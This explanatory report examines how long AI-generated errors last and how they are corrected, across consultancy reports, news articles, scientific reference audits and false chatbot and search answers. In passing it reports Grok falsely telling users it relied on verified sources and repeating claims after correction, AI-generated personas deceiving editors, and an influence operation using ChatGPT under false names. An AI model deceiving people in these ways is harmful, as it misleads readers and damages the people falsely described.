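The reissued report's methodology section disclosed AI support for the technical analysis, which the department had approved in advance, but apparently not the AI use that had caused the errors. Rudge called the disclosure a confession and concluded that AI had done the core analysis, so the recommendations couldn't be trusted. The released letters point to a narrower failure in the citations and the legal summary. A fuller disclosure would have helped readers judge which parts of the report to doubt.

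Deloitte repaid A$97,587, less than a quarter of its fee. According to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the finance department said it had first learned of the errors from the press. Deloitte (2025) formally apologised on 14 October, 53 days after the first query.

The reissue also needed correcting. In its letter of 22 August, Deloitte had proposed replacing all six citations of one invented Crawford book with the same real book chapter. It had also proposed replacing an invented article on social security, attributed to another scholar, with a real one she wrote about Australia's information commissioner. A real work may not support the claim for which an invented one was cited. Karp later reported that the reissue contained new citation errors and that two academics doubted their cited works were relevant.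 The department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists another corrected version on 3 February 2026, 173 days after the original went online.

### Consultancy reports and a book

KPMG, another of the four largest firms, published a report on AI and customer service in October 2025. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, checked its 45 references and judged only five accurate. According to Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI*, 28 of the others resembled a real source but had wrong titles or other false details, and 12 were too vague to judge.

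This tally makes the references look more invented than they were. One item that GPTZero classed as a hallucination, for example, was a real announcement about a Škoda voice assistant, cited with the wrong title and date. GPTZero also has a commercial interest in finding such errors. The stronger evidence came from the organisations KPMG had used as examples. The Swiss bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the Financial Times that KPMG's claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading, according to *KPMG pulls report on AI usage due to apparent hallucinations* (2026). KPMG removed the report and said it would investigate.

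The OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) dates the exposure to 12 June 2026. By then the claims had stood for about eight months, while the removal took a few days at most. KPMG's endnotes probably helped to hide the errors, since they usually gave a title, publisher and year but no web address. The organisations in the case studies could have spotted the false claims immediately, but they may never have read KPMG's report. Meanwhile, several trade publications and a Czech newspaper repeated its claims.

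PwC Middle East had an even longer delay. GPTZero's researchers found invented citations in four of its reports, published between 2024 and 2026, according to *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI incidents. The OECD dates the case to July 2026, so the oldest report had been out for at least a year and a half. The OECD's summaries of both cases are AI-generated, so they are weaker evidence than the press reports.

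Most of the delay in correcting Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* came after the errors were discovered. Five days after the book came out, a New York Times reporter asked for the source of one quotation, attributed to an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the American military research agency. The Times ran the story on its front page two days later. Rosenbaum eventually counted 26 faulty quotations. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026), he says five rounds of editing caught obvious errors, such as dead links, but missed some that read smoothly. By October he was describing a new edition with a corrected quotation, but copies of the first edition remain unchanged.

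### What separates fast corrections from slow ones

In the four cases where the dates of both steps are known exactly or within a limit, someone noticed the error within eight days. The errors at KPMG and Science took months to notice. One difference is whether anyone had a reason to check a particular detail. Shambaugh knew what he had written, and Rudge knew his colleague's work. The errors in the consultancy reports stayed up until a company searched for invented references.

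Editors often couldn't detect the fake articles just by reading them. The Mississippi Free Press's opinion editor found nothing odd about the AI-written column until its author sent an invoice under a different name. Wired had caught a fake freelancer in 2025 after a similarly unusual request for payment. Science learned of its impersonator when the real journalist, Caroline Williams, warned editors online. Even then, the magazine hadn't identified a specific factual error in the article, although two of its quotations had come from other writers' stories. All three articles might have stayed up if the impostors had been more careful.

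An error is much easier to confirm when it involves real people who can be reached, though someone still has to ask them. Crawford could say that she hadn't written the books attributed to her in Deloitte's footnotes. Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local in Toronto, exposed a freelancer called Victoria Goldiee by contacting people quoted in her articles, who said they had never spoken to her. The Scottish law journal removed its Goldiee article within two months of publishing it, while the website Outrider had left one up since 2024.

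Editors checking a suspect article may be unable to get answers from its author. Canadian outlets published more than two dozen articles by Daniel Robson, apparently an AI-generated persona. When the Ottawa Citizen asked to meet him, Robson cited emergency dental surgery and a trip to France, then broke off contact. The newspaper had run three of his opinion pieces in 2025 and removed them only after the news site Türkiye Today raised doubts in September 2026. Another editor had trusted Robson partly because other Canadian publications had already published his work.

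There is only weak evidence that publishers also delay corrections to avoid admitting that they used AI. Ars Technica acknowledged AI use after a fast correction, and the New York Times did so after a slow one. Crikey, an Australian news site that bans AI writing, removed an article the day after publication, once a professor complained and the author confirmed using ChatGPT. The ban made the decision easier, since Crikey didn't have to establish that anything in the article was false.

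Reluctance to admit AI use seems to affect the content of corrections more than their speed. McClatchy, which owns the Sacramento Bee, tells its journalists that its AI rewriting tool doesn't invent or change facts. In April 2026 a sentence in the tool's version of a story merged the experiences of different women who had accused a politician of assault. Someone deleted the sentence, but the paper published no correction, apparently against company policy, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026). McClatchy said an editor had found the attribution unclear. The Dutch edition of Harper's Bazaar corrected a book list after an author on the list complained in January 2025, but admitted using AI only when the broadcaster NOS asked.

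Courts and governments have had similar cases. The *hallucinations* page of the technology blog Techdirt links to a July 2025 report about a judge who withdrew an opinion containing apparent AI errors, although nobody would confirm that AI had written it. The page also covers South Africa's withdrawal, by May 2026, of an AI policy with fake citations.

People don't always correct errors they know about. Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, realised late in 2025 that two posts on his newsletter contained AI-invented quotations, but he didn't correct them. He admitted the problem at least two months later, after the Dutch newspaper NRC reported in March 2026 that 15 of his 53 posts had quotations it couldn't verify. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, he had attributed made-up quotations to eight commentators, academics and journalists and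 presented them as coming from one of its special issues, in which none of the eight appeared.

A single complaint can uncover many more errors. In January 2023, after a complaint about one AI-written article, the technology site CNET checked all 77 it had published and corrected 41. In 2025, Business Insider began with two essays by a fake freelancer and ended up removing 38, because it doubted the authorship or accuracy of the others. The other articles had not been corrected before those first complaints. This suggests that many AI errors remain in publications that have never made such a check.

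Copies of the same article are also corrected at different times. A freelancer working for King Features, a syndication company, used AI to produce the summer reading list of nonexistent books that the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer ran in May 2025. The Sun-Times removed the list from its electronic edition, but each newspaper that had bought the section containing it had to make its own correction. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that an operation based in Iran had used ChatGPT to place almost 100 articles under false names. One Florida newspaper took down a column from the operation, but what appears to be the same column stayed online at another.

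### Sites that never correct

All these publishers had an editor or executive whom an outsider could embarrass, but some sites that seem to rely on AI-generated text have nobody who answers. In June 2026 Techdirt republished an account by Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, about a site called News-USA Today. Over two months the site had quoted five EFF experts who don't exist. Richman couldn't prove that AI had invented them, but the pattern is consistent with that.

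The EFF was well placed to report the error because it knows who works there. It wrote to the contacts listed on the site and got no reply. On 9 June, after those attempts, News-USA Today published another article, which quoted another invented person, "Jared Cohen", as the EFF's executive director.

Outside pressure can lead to corrections when a network of sites has an identifiable owner. Brown Brothers Media, the buyer of struggling news sites that halted publication in September 2026, told Futurism that it had begun removing or correcting articles with fake bylines in May. But Futurism found that the company's sites still appeared to be publishing fully AI-generated articles, now credited to editorial teams. Changing a byline does not correct any false statements in the article.

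## How long do invented references stay in the scientific record?

Most of the invented references that audits have found in scientific papers are still there. Researchers can say this with some confidence because a cited work either exists or doesn't, and public catalogues list most scientific works. A program can therefore look up millions of references, including those no reader has questioned. No comparable catalogue lists everything a politician has said, or every firm that uses AI in customer service.

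### Counting references that lead nowhere

In their audit of 111 million references, Zhao and colleagues searched for each title in two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and, if that failed, in Google Scholar. They estimated the share of invented references as the rise in the share they couldn't find since language models came into wide use. For example, if 1.0 percent of references couldn't be found in 2021 and 1.4 percent couldn't be found in a later month, they would estimate that language models invented 0.4 percent of that month's references. Any one missing reference from that month would then have a 29 percent chance (0.4/1.4) of being invented.

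The table gives the results for August 2025, the last month of data. Preprints are papers that authors post before peer review.

| Collection | Contents | Invented share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology preprints | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
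| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

They reached their total of 146,932 invented references for 2025 by assuming that these trends continued to December and that the failure rate would have stayed level without language models. In support of the second assumption, the rise appears in all four collections, and within arXiv the fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing tend to have more invented references (a correlation of 0.44). New works take time to enter the catalogues, which could inflate the failure rate for recent papers, but the Google Scholar search should have caught many of these works.

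The method also misses some false references because it checks only titles. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes a reference with a real title and the right conference but entirely wrong authors, all prominent in the field. The audit checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed that 30, in 14 papers, were invented. At SIGCSE, a large conference in the field, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, with all 17 in seven papers. These counts are small, but a person confirmed each invented reference.

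### Moderators and peer reviewers

A preprint site or journal could stop an invented reference before it reaches readers. arXiv's moderators, who use screening software, decide which submissions to post. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found that invented references were about 4.5 times as common in them as in accepted ones. But an estimated 78.8 percent of all invented references were in accepted manuscripts. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected the manuscripts containing the rest because of other faults.

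Most invented references remain after peer review. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there. This figure covers only preprints that a journal accepted, so it doesn't count invented references that journals kept out by rejecting manuscripts. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had markedly fewer invented references, and the least influential tenth had markedly more. Among the other journals, influence made no consistent difference.

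Reviewers rarely look up references one by one. Earlier reviews found errors in about a quarter of references in medical journals, according to *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Invented references are also hard to spot by reading. In a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were invented, but each of the 18 fitted the paper's narrow topic, named real urologists and had a plausible date.

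Authors may also have trouble noticing invented references. In the arXiv data, last authors on affected papers had published 62 percent fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable papers. Invented references were much less common in papers by larger teams, perhaps because more people had read the reference list.

### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues reported an audit of medical papers in a letter to The Lancet, which appeared on 7 May 2026, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. They scanned 2.5 million papers that PubMed Central had made freely available between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland. Retraction Watch reports 4,406 invented references, but CIDRAP also has 4,046, so Retraction Watch probably swapped two digits.

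About one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' data. Topaz's team attributes the timing to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a submission. That delay can't fully explain it, because preprints appear on arXiv within days and the rise there began at about the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that AI tools had by then begun to search for literature and write citations automatically.

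The two audits produced very different figures for invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central took in 8,140 in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years of papers. The main reason is probably how the Lancet audit selected references. It compared the text of each reference with the catalogue record for its identifier, a number assigned to a particular paper. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so the audit could include it only if the reference carried another paper's number. The audit left out 29 million of the 126 million references it collected, and Practical Neurology lists among the audit's limitations that it excluded references without PubMed identifiers.

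It is not clear how invented works get real numbers. A language model may make up a number that happens to belong to another paper. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article suggested that software at publishers or at PubMed Central automatically attaches the closest match. The commenter also searched reference lists for works credited to both "Doe J" and "Smith J", common placeholder names, and reported finding more than 300 suspicious articles. One, in a materials-science journal outside the scope of the Lancet audit, had at least nine apparently invented references.

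Topaz's team estimated that 91 percent of the references its system flagged were invented, which would mean about 360 of the 4,046 were flagged wrongly. The team did not estimate how many invented references the system missed, so the Lancet figure is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' figure is an estimate of the total and could be too high or too low.

### What the 98 percent figure means

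Publishers had not acted on 98.4 percent of the affected papers when Topaz's team checked in February 2026, but many of the papers were new. Based on the yearly rates, and assuming PubMed Central added papers at a steady pace, about three-quarters of the 2,810 came out in 2025 or later, and more than a tenth had been public for less than two months. Some publishers may also have been unaware of the problem, since there may have been no complaints about a paper before the audit flagged it.

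The figure shows that no one acts on most invented references in the months after publication. It can't show how many publishers would correct a paper once told about the invented references. Checking the same 2,810 papers again a year or two after the audit would answer that much better.

### How long withdrawals take

The few papers that journals have withdrawn give some idea of the delay. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, an article from the Chinese science outlet The Intellectual, describe three cases. The one with the clearest dates is a commentary on immune tissue in the ageing brain, which PNAS published on 29 September 2025 and retracted 280 days later, on 6 July 2026. Its authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and hadn't checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references didn't appear in any public database. The commentary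 also included an AI-generated figure, which broke the journal's rules.

A journal retracted a paper on Hong Kong's falling fertility much faster, on 15 December 2025, two months after publication. The paper's senior author, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, had requested the retraction, so the editors faced no resistance. The Journal of Medical Ethics took at least eight months to retract a September 2025 paper whose only author was an American high-school student. The journal also found evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review, which may have lengthened the investigation. The article doesn't include the dates of the first complaints about these papers, so we can't tell how long the problems went unnoticed and how long the journals took to act.

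Some journals correct the paper instead. Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references* concerns two papers on football by the editor-in-chief of Biology of Sport, the Polish journal that published them. A commenter on PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss published papers, reported that one paper cited 2 nonexistent works and the other cited 16. The editor denied using AI and promised to fix the references after Retraction Watch asked about them.

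A complaint can also have no visible effect. In November 2025 the DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences published an article that criticised PubPeer as open to misuse. PubPeer users soon pointed out five references that didn't appear to exist. The article also credited a cofounder of Retraction Watch with a Nature article he hadn't written. A year later the journal still hadn't updated the article.

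PubPeer has released figures on a much larger group, 20,784 papers that had comments on the site before a journal retracted them. The median time from first comment to retraction was 10 months. The papers had all kinds of faults, including faked images and plagiarism, and many predate ChatGPT. The PNAS and Journal of Medical Ethics cases were not much faster, although an invented reference should be quicker to confirm than a manipulated image. Their delays are measured from publication rather than from a first comment. The PubPeer median excludes papers that drew comments but were never retracted. At this pace, if complaints made when the Lancet audit came out in May 2026 led to retractions, those would typically come in March 2027.

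Journals can publish an expression of concern, a notice that they have doubts about a paper, while they investigate. This could warn readers earlier, but in practice it doesn't seem to come any sooner. Among the more than 2,500 papers that had PubPeer comments before such a notice, the median wait for the notice was 11 months.

### How invented references get cited again

While a paper remains uncorrected, its invented references can spread. Many researchers use the search engine Google Scholar to check whether a work exists. Google Scholar extracts references from the papers it finds, and when it has no document for a listed work, it may create an entry anyway, labelled "CITATION". A researcher who looks up an invented reference can then find a title, authors and a list of papers that cite it, and may conclude that the work is real. If the researcher cites it too, the entry gains another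 citation and looks more convincing to the next person.

In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) traces an invented reference credited to two real education researchers, who have written on similar topics but never published that work. Papers apparently from 2019 and 2021 had already cited it, so ChatGPT probably did not originate it. People also create such references, for instance by merging two real works into one. Invented references were already spreading before language models added many more of them.

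Zhao and colleagues found that the share of references that have a Google Scholar entry but no real publication behind them has risen steeply since 2024 in all four of their collections. This also affects their own count, because they accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar had consistent evidence that several papers cited a work with the same title. An invented work that enough authors copy would pass this test, so such audits could increasingly miss the inventions that spread furthest.

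The University of Eastern Finland reports that other articles have already cited some of the invented references in the Lancet audit, and that some appear in systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatment. Retracting the paper that introduced a reference doesn't correct the later papers that cite it. A journal can mark that first paper, but the invented work has no publisher who could retract it or add a warning to its Google Scholar entry. Topaz's team therefore wants indexing services to flag the reference itself, so that anyone who looks it up sees the warning.

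The claims in an affected paper can spread as well. Tay, who works at Singapore Management University's library, warns that later authors may rely on its claims without checking the evidence. Reviews then summarise and cite the paper repeatedly until its claims look like a consensus. Language models can also learn from these papers in training.

### Retract or correct?

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of the medical journals JAMA and JAMA Pediatrics, argue that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference. In their commentary on the Lancet audit, they reason that authors are responsible for everything in a paper, and that retractions might make other authors check their references more carefully. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision to retract should depend on how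 much the reference supports the paper's results.

Topaz would retract a paper if the invented references are central to its conclusions, as in the one where 18 of 30 were invented, and correct it if one or two are incidental. This would spare most of the affected papers from retraction, since 2,564 of the 2,810 (91 percent) had only one or two invented references. He thinks many of these were honest mistakes by authors who hadn't checked an AI tool's output.

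Much of the dispute is about what an invented reference implies about the rest of the paper. Some commenters on Retraction Watch's article argued that authors who cite a nonexistent work clearly haven't read it, so nothing else in the paper deserves trust. The PNAS case is a partial counterexample, because its authors say they started with the identifiers of real papers and lost them during formatting. Such authors can restore the original source, but authors who never had one must look for a replacement after making the claim, as Deloitte did with its Australian report, and the replacement may not support the claim.

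An attempted correction can introduce more invented references. Retraction Watch reports that a librarian found that 12 of the 14 references in an article in Digestive Diseases and Sciences didn't exist. The author said she had submitted the wrong list by mistake and sent a new one, which contained more nonexistent works. Her third list had real references.

The choice of remedy also affects how quickly a journal can act. If every invented reference meant retraction, an editor would only have to establish that the work doesn't exist, which usually takes minutes. Basing the remedy on how much the paper depends on the reference is fairer to careless authors whose papers are otherwise sound, but someone who knows the subject must judge each case. Deciding whether there was misconduct takes longer still. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, notes that misconduct requires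 intent and that an author's institution has to decide whether there was any. A journal could avoid much of this delay by marking the false reference immediately and deciding on retraction later.

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the Lancet audit "simplistic" because it gave every invented reference the same weight. Invented references matter most in review articles, whose conclusions rest on the works they cite, and the audit found 57 percent more of them per paper in reviews than in other articles. People would have had to read thousands of papers to separate the important references from the trivial ones, but checking a small sample would have been feasible and useful.

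Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, took the findings seriously but objected that the letter gave few details of its method. Topaz's team had validated its AI system on 500 records, but she wanted to know more about how the team had designed the system and corrected its errors. Her objection casts more doubt on the exact count than on the trend, since Zhao and colleagues also found a sharp rise using a different method.

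Hosseini considers invented references the "tip of the iceberg", because AI tools also produce references to real works that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete. Zhao and colleagues likewise think that citing real works for claims they don't make is more common than inventing references, and harder to detect. A program can confirm in seconds that a paper exists, but finding out whether it supports a sentence means reading both. Nobody has measured how long errors of this kind last.

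### Checking references before publication

The simplest way to shorten the delay is to catch invented references before a paper appears. *CiteAnchor* (2026) reports that ICLR and NeurIPS, two of the largest AI conferences, used automated reference checks in 2026 and passed the flagged references to human reviewers. GPTZero, the detection company that examined KPMG's report, had already found more than 50 invented references in ICLR 2026 submissions, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*.

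People still have to check flagged references, because a flag doesn't prove that a reference is false. The Decoder's article describes CiteAudit, a free tool that checks up to 500 references a day for each user. In one example it flagged two of 34 references, giving reasons such as a mismatched identifier or a slightly different title. A reviewer can settle such cases quickly if the tool shows the record it found. An editor with thousands of submissions may struggle with even a few false alarms per paper.

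Journals are at different stages in screening for invented references. According to 李 and 梅, the Science journals already check references automatically and said they had found no invented ones in their published papers, while JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine said they had tools to check for them. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns manuscripts with doubtful references to their authors, and usually rejects a manuscript if more than a small proportion of its references are doubtful. PLOS was still exploring its options in May 2026. These are the publishers' own accounts, and none gave figures for how many invented references their checks catch.

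Language models are also inventing fewer references. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known experiments on newer models. In one of the original experiments, from 2023, 55 percent of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented anything. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* of 28 November 2026 carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past".

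This may prove right for the best models, but it is too early to say so of published papers, partly because authors don't all use the newest models. Queen and Zou class a finding as expired when the fitted trend falls to a fifth of the original effect or less. By that standard, this experiment's finding would count as expired even if as many as 11 percent of references were still fake, and they note that some models still invent references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), the Lancet audit's team asked 26 models to supply references for passages from medical papers and judged the results still unreliable, though the task differed from the one in this experiment.

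Even a low rate of invented references can do damage when many authors rely on the same tools. Zhao and colleagues estimated that only about 0.27 percent of references in PubMed Central in August 2025 were invented. An author who took every reference from a model that invents one in a hundred, and checked none of them, would have almost four times that rate. Because journals take time to publish, many papers written with the models of late 2026 will appear only in 2027, so no audit can yet show whether the improvement has reached published papers.

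Better models and checks on new submissions don't remove invented references from papers already published. Topaz told Retraction Watch that this contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better". His team wants publishers to run the same checks on their back catalogues and to correct or retract the papers whose conclusions are affected.

Some editors have done more than publish a notice. After Disability Studies Quarterly retracted an article with invented references, its editor wrote to the six scholars the article had falsely cited, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). One of them, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, was surprised to hear from the editor and suspects that most invented citations are never discovered.

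## How is a false answer from a chatbot or search summary put right?

An invented reference stays on a page, where an editor can mark it as false, but a chatbot's answer usually has no such page, and the next person who asks gets a new answer. There is no sign in any of the cases below that the company later told the people who had received a false answer that it was false.

A provider can correct only future answers, and even that is hard to confirm from outside. Suppose a false answer appeared in every search before a repair and still appears in one search in twenty afterward. If each answer is independent of the last, someone who repeats the search ten times has a 60 percent chance of never seeing the false answer (0.95^10). They would need 59 correct results in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in twenty.

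### Two false summaries from Google

The solar contractor Wolf River Electric (2025) says in a complaint to a Minnesota court that Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. Wolf River's employees found the claim on or around 2 September 2024. Of the four sources the Overview cited, two were about a real lawsuit against other solar firms and did not mention Wolf River. The other two, a newspaper article and a customer review, did not say that the attorney general was suing it.

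Removing that one summary wouldn't have solved the problem. Google's search box suggested several other searches, such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement", and these produced different false summaries. One dated the lawsuit to 2022, and another linked the company to court judgments that had returned more than $300,000 to consumers. Google says its suggestions reflect real searches, so customers who looked into the rumour may have made it more prominent.

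Google said it "acted quickly to fix it", according to the marketing news site PPC Land. But on 11 November 2025, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" again produced text saying the attorney general was suing the company. That was 435 days after the discovery and eight months after Wolf River sued. Both accounts could be true if Google fixed the searches it knew about and a different wording then brought the claim back.

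Wolf River itself also tried to correct the falsehood, but one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claim was untrue. The company has documented about $388,000 in cancelled contracts. Its estimate of nearly $25 million in lost sales for 2024 is much harder to verify, because most people who decide not to buy solar panels don't say why.

The false summary about Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, may have disappeared sooner. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, confronted him with a Google AI Overview that called him a sex offender, and cancelled his concert. Google replied that month that Overviews are "dynamic and frequently changing" and that it uses such errors to improve them. MacIsaac sued in February 2026, and the summary no longer appeared by the time Search Engine Journal's *Google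 Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* covered the lawsuit. Nobody has established when the summary first appeared, so it is unknown how long the correction took.

The First Nation publicly apologised to MacIsaac. His lawsuit alleged that Google never contacted him, apologised or issued a retraction. Ridder (2026) reported for the Canadian Press, in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, that he had sought $1.5 million but ended the case on 29 July 2026. The court notice gives no reason and neither side answered questions, so the strength of his claim can't be judged from the outcome.

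### False answers that came back

Complaint dates are available for three other disputes with Google. Two German publishers objected to Overviews linking them to subscription scams, and the judgment by Munich Regional Court I (2026) records what happened next. The author James Keene, whose undercover work for the FBI inspired a television series, objected to an Overview stating that he was serving a life sentence for three murders. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises his complaint. The activist Robby Starbuck objected to false statements from Google's chatbots, according to Judge Adams's opinion in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026).

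| Subject of the false answers | Google first told | Latest false answer reported | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf River Electric | By mid-March 2025 | 11 November 2025 | About 8 months |
| Two Munich publishers | 2 February 2026 | 10 February 2026 | 8 days |
| James Keene | 27 May 2025 | 28 September 2026 | About 16 months |
| Robby Starbuck | 13 December 2023 | 17 October 2025 | About 22 months |

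The dates for Keene and Starbuck are allegations that no court has tested. Keene says Google privately apologised for an "unknown error", yet in June 2026 an Overview again described him as serving a life sentence. By September the disputed claims had changed, and one Overview called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin".

These cases probably make Google look slower than it usually is, since people whose complaints it resolves have less reason to sue. But the last reported false answer is only the last one that somebody noticed and saved, so the false answers may have continued after it.

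### What a provider can change

The narrowest fix is to stop showing a summary for a particular search. This can take effect quickly and leaves the ordinary results in place, but it may miss other wordings of the same question. For example, a block on "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" wouldn't necessarily cover "wolf river electric complaint".

A filter on a name covers more wordings. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely described him as having gone to prison for bribery. The filter kept ChatGPT from repeating that falsehood, but also from stating that Hood had helped to expose the bribery. It also affected everyone else named Brian Hood. OpenAI had blocked another name, David Mayer, by mistake and restored it within days.

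A provider can also change which web pages the system uses. This helps when a page is wrong, but in the Munich case the system had misread its source. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the Overview drew on a warning about another company. Removing that page would have hidden an apparently useful warning. In later summaries, Google instead told readers not to confuse the publishers with the dubious firm, a change it attributed to a revision through machine learning.

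A change to a chatbot's general instructions takes effect at once for every user, even if the change is a mistake. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* describes two such failures. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, which its maker, xAI, blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July an update added instructions not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims and to treat media viewpoints as biased. Grok then praised Hitler, and xAI had to remove posts.

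Apple responded to false news alerts by suspending the AI summaries that produced them. In December 2024, an iPhone summary of BBC news alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC made its complaint public on 13 December, and Apple promised clearer labels on 6 January 2025. By then, another alert had named the winner of the world darts championship before the final took place. On 16 January, 34 days after the complaint became public, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software. It did the same in the public version on 27 January. The suspension was sure to prevent further errors, but it also removed accurate summaries and did not correct the false alerts for people who had already read them.

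The slowest option is to retrain or replace the model, which can take months. The model has no single entry for a person that engineers can edit. Starbuck's case suggests that a new model may not solve the problem. In 2023 he complained that Google's chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist. Google folded Bard into its newer Gemini system in February 2024. According to Starbuck, by August 2025 Google's AI was inventing accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record, and citing made-up sources. His complaint is vague about the period in between, so it doesn't show whether the original claim survived the change of model.

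### Grok's public replies

Grok's replies on X are public posts, so other users can answer them or propose a Community Note, and the company can delete them. Many of these replies are fact-checks, so an error can persuade people that something true is false.

In August 2025 a photographer for the news agency AFP published a picture of Mariam Dawwas, a severely malnourished nine-year-old girl in Gaza City. Grok told users that it showed a Yemeni child in 2018. When challenged, Grok replied that it relied on verified sources, and it repeated the error the next day. People accused a French lawmaker of spreading disinformation for sharing the genuine photograph. Grok had also misidentified a picture of a girl seeking food in Gaza, taken on 26 July, as one from Syria in 2014. Users then called for the real picture to be labelled misinformation. The error about Dawwas lasted at least a day, but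 it is not known when Grok stopped making either error.

The timing of corrections is slightly better documented for the shooting at Sydney's Bondi Beach on 14 December 2025. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) describes three errors. Grok called a video of a bystander wrestling a gun from an attacker an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. It identified a photograph of the same bystander as an Israeli hostage, and it attributed another scene from the attack to a cyclone. It withdrew the cyclone claim after a user pressed it to look again. AFP reported the withdrawal on 17 December, so that error stood for three days at most. AFP mentions no withdrawal of the other two. xAI responded to AFP's request for comment with an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies."

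Even when Grok admits an error, the admission appears in only one conversation. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which had more than 6.8 million views in June 2025. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and received 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared, Grok accepted in 31 percent of its replies that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, so someone who asked only once would probably not have seen the error. Replies sometimes contradicted each other within the same minute. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of the note's first known appearance, but some later replies were still wrong.

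Telling a chatbot that it is wrong doesn't always correct it. During the war in March 2026, Grok identified a real video of burning drainage canals in Tehran as a 2017 wildfire in California. Users added notes and posted footage of the California fire. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, publicly told Grok to revise its answer in light of the note, but it repeated the claim. A message like Bier's becomes part of the text the model processes before its next reply, but it doesn't change the model itself.

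Deletion can also leave readers uninformed. That month Grok described a video of a fire at Glasgow's Central Station as showing a building in Tel Aviv after a missile attack. The reply later disappeared, and Grok then described the fire as a 2024 house fire in Tel Aviv, which was also false.

### Defamation suits

A person who can't get a false answer fixed can sue for defamation (harming someone's reputation with a false statement), but this is slow in the United States. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely told the journalist Fred Riehl that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl confirmed within 90 minutes that this was untrue. Walters sued OpenAI that June and lost on 19 May 2025, almost two years later.

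*Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) gives the court's three reasons. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and contradictions, and Riehl himself didn't believe it. Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. The court treated him as a public figure in this debate, so he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations counted against a finding of actual malice. Third, Walters admitted that the answer hadn't harmed him.

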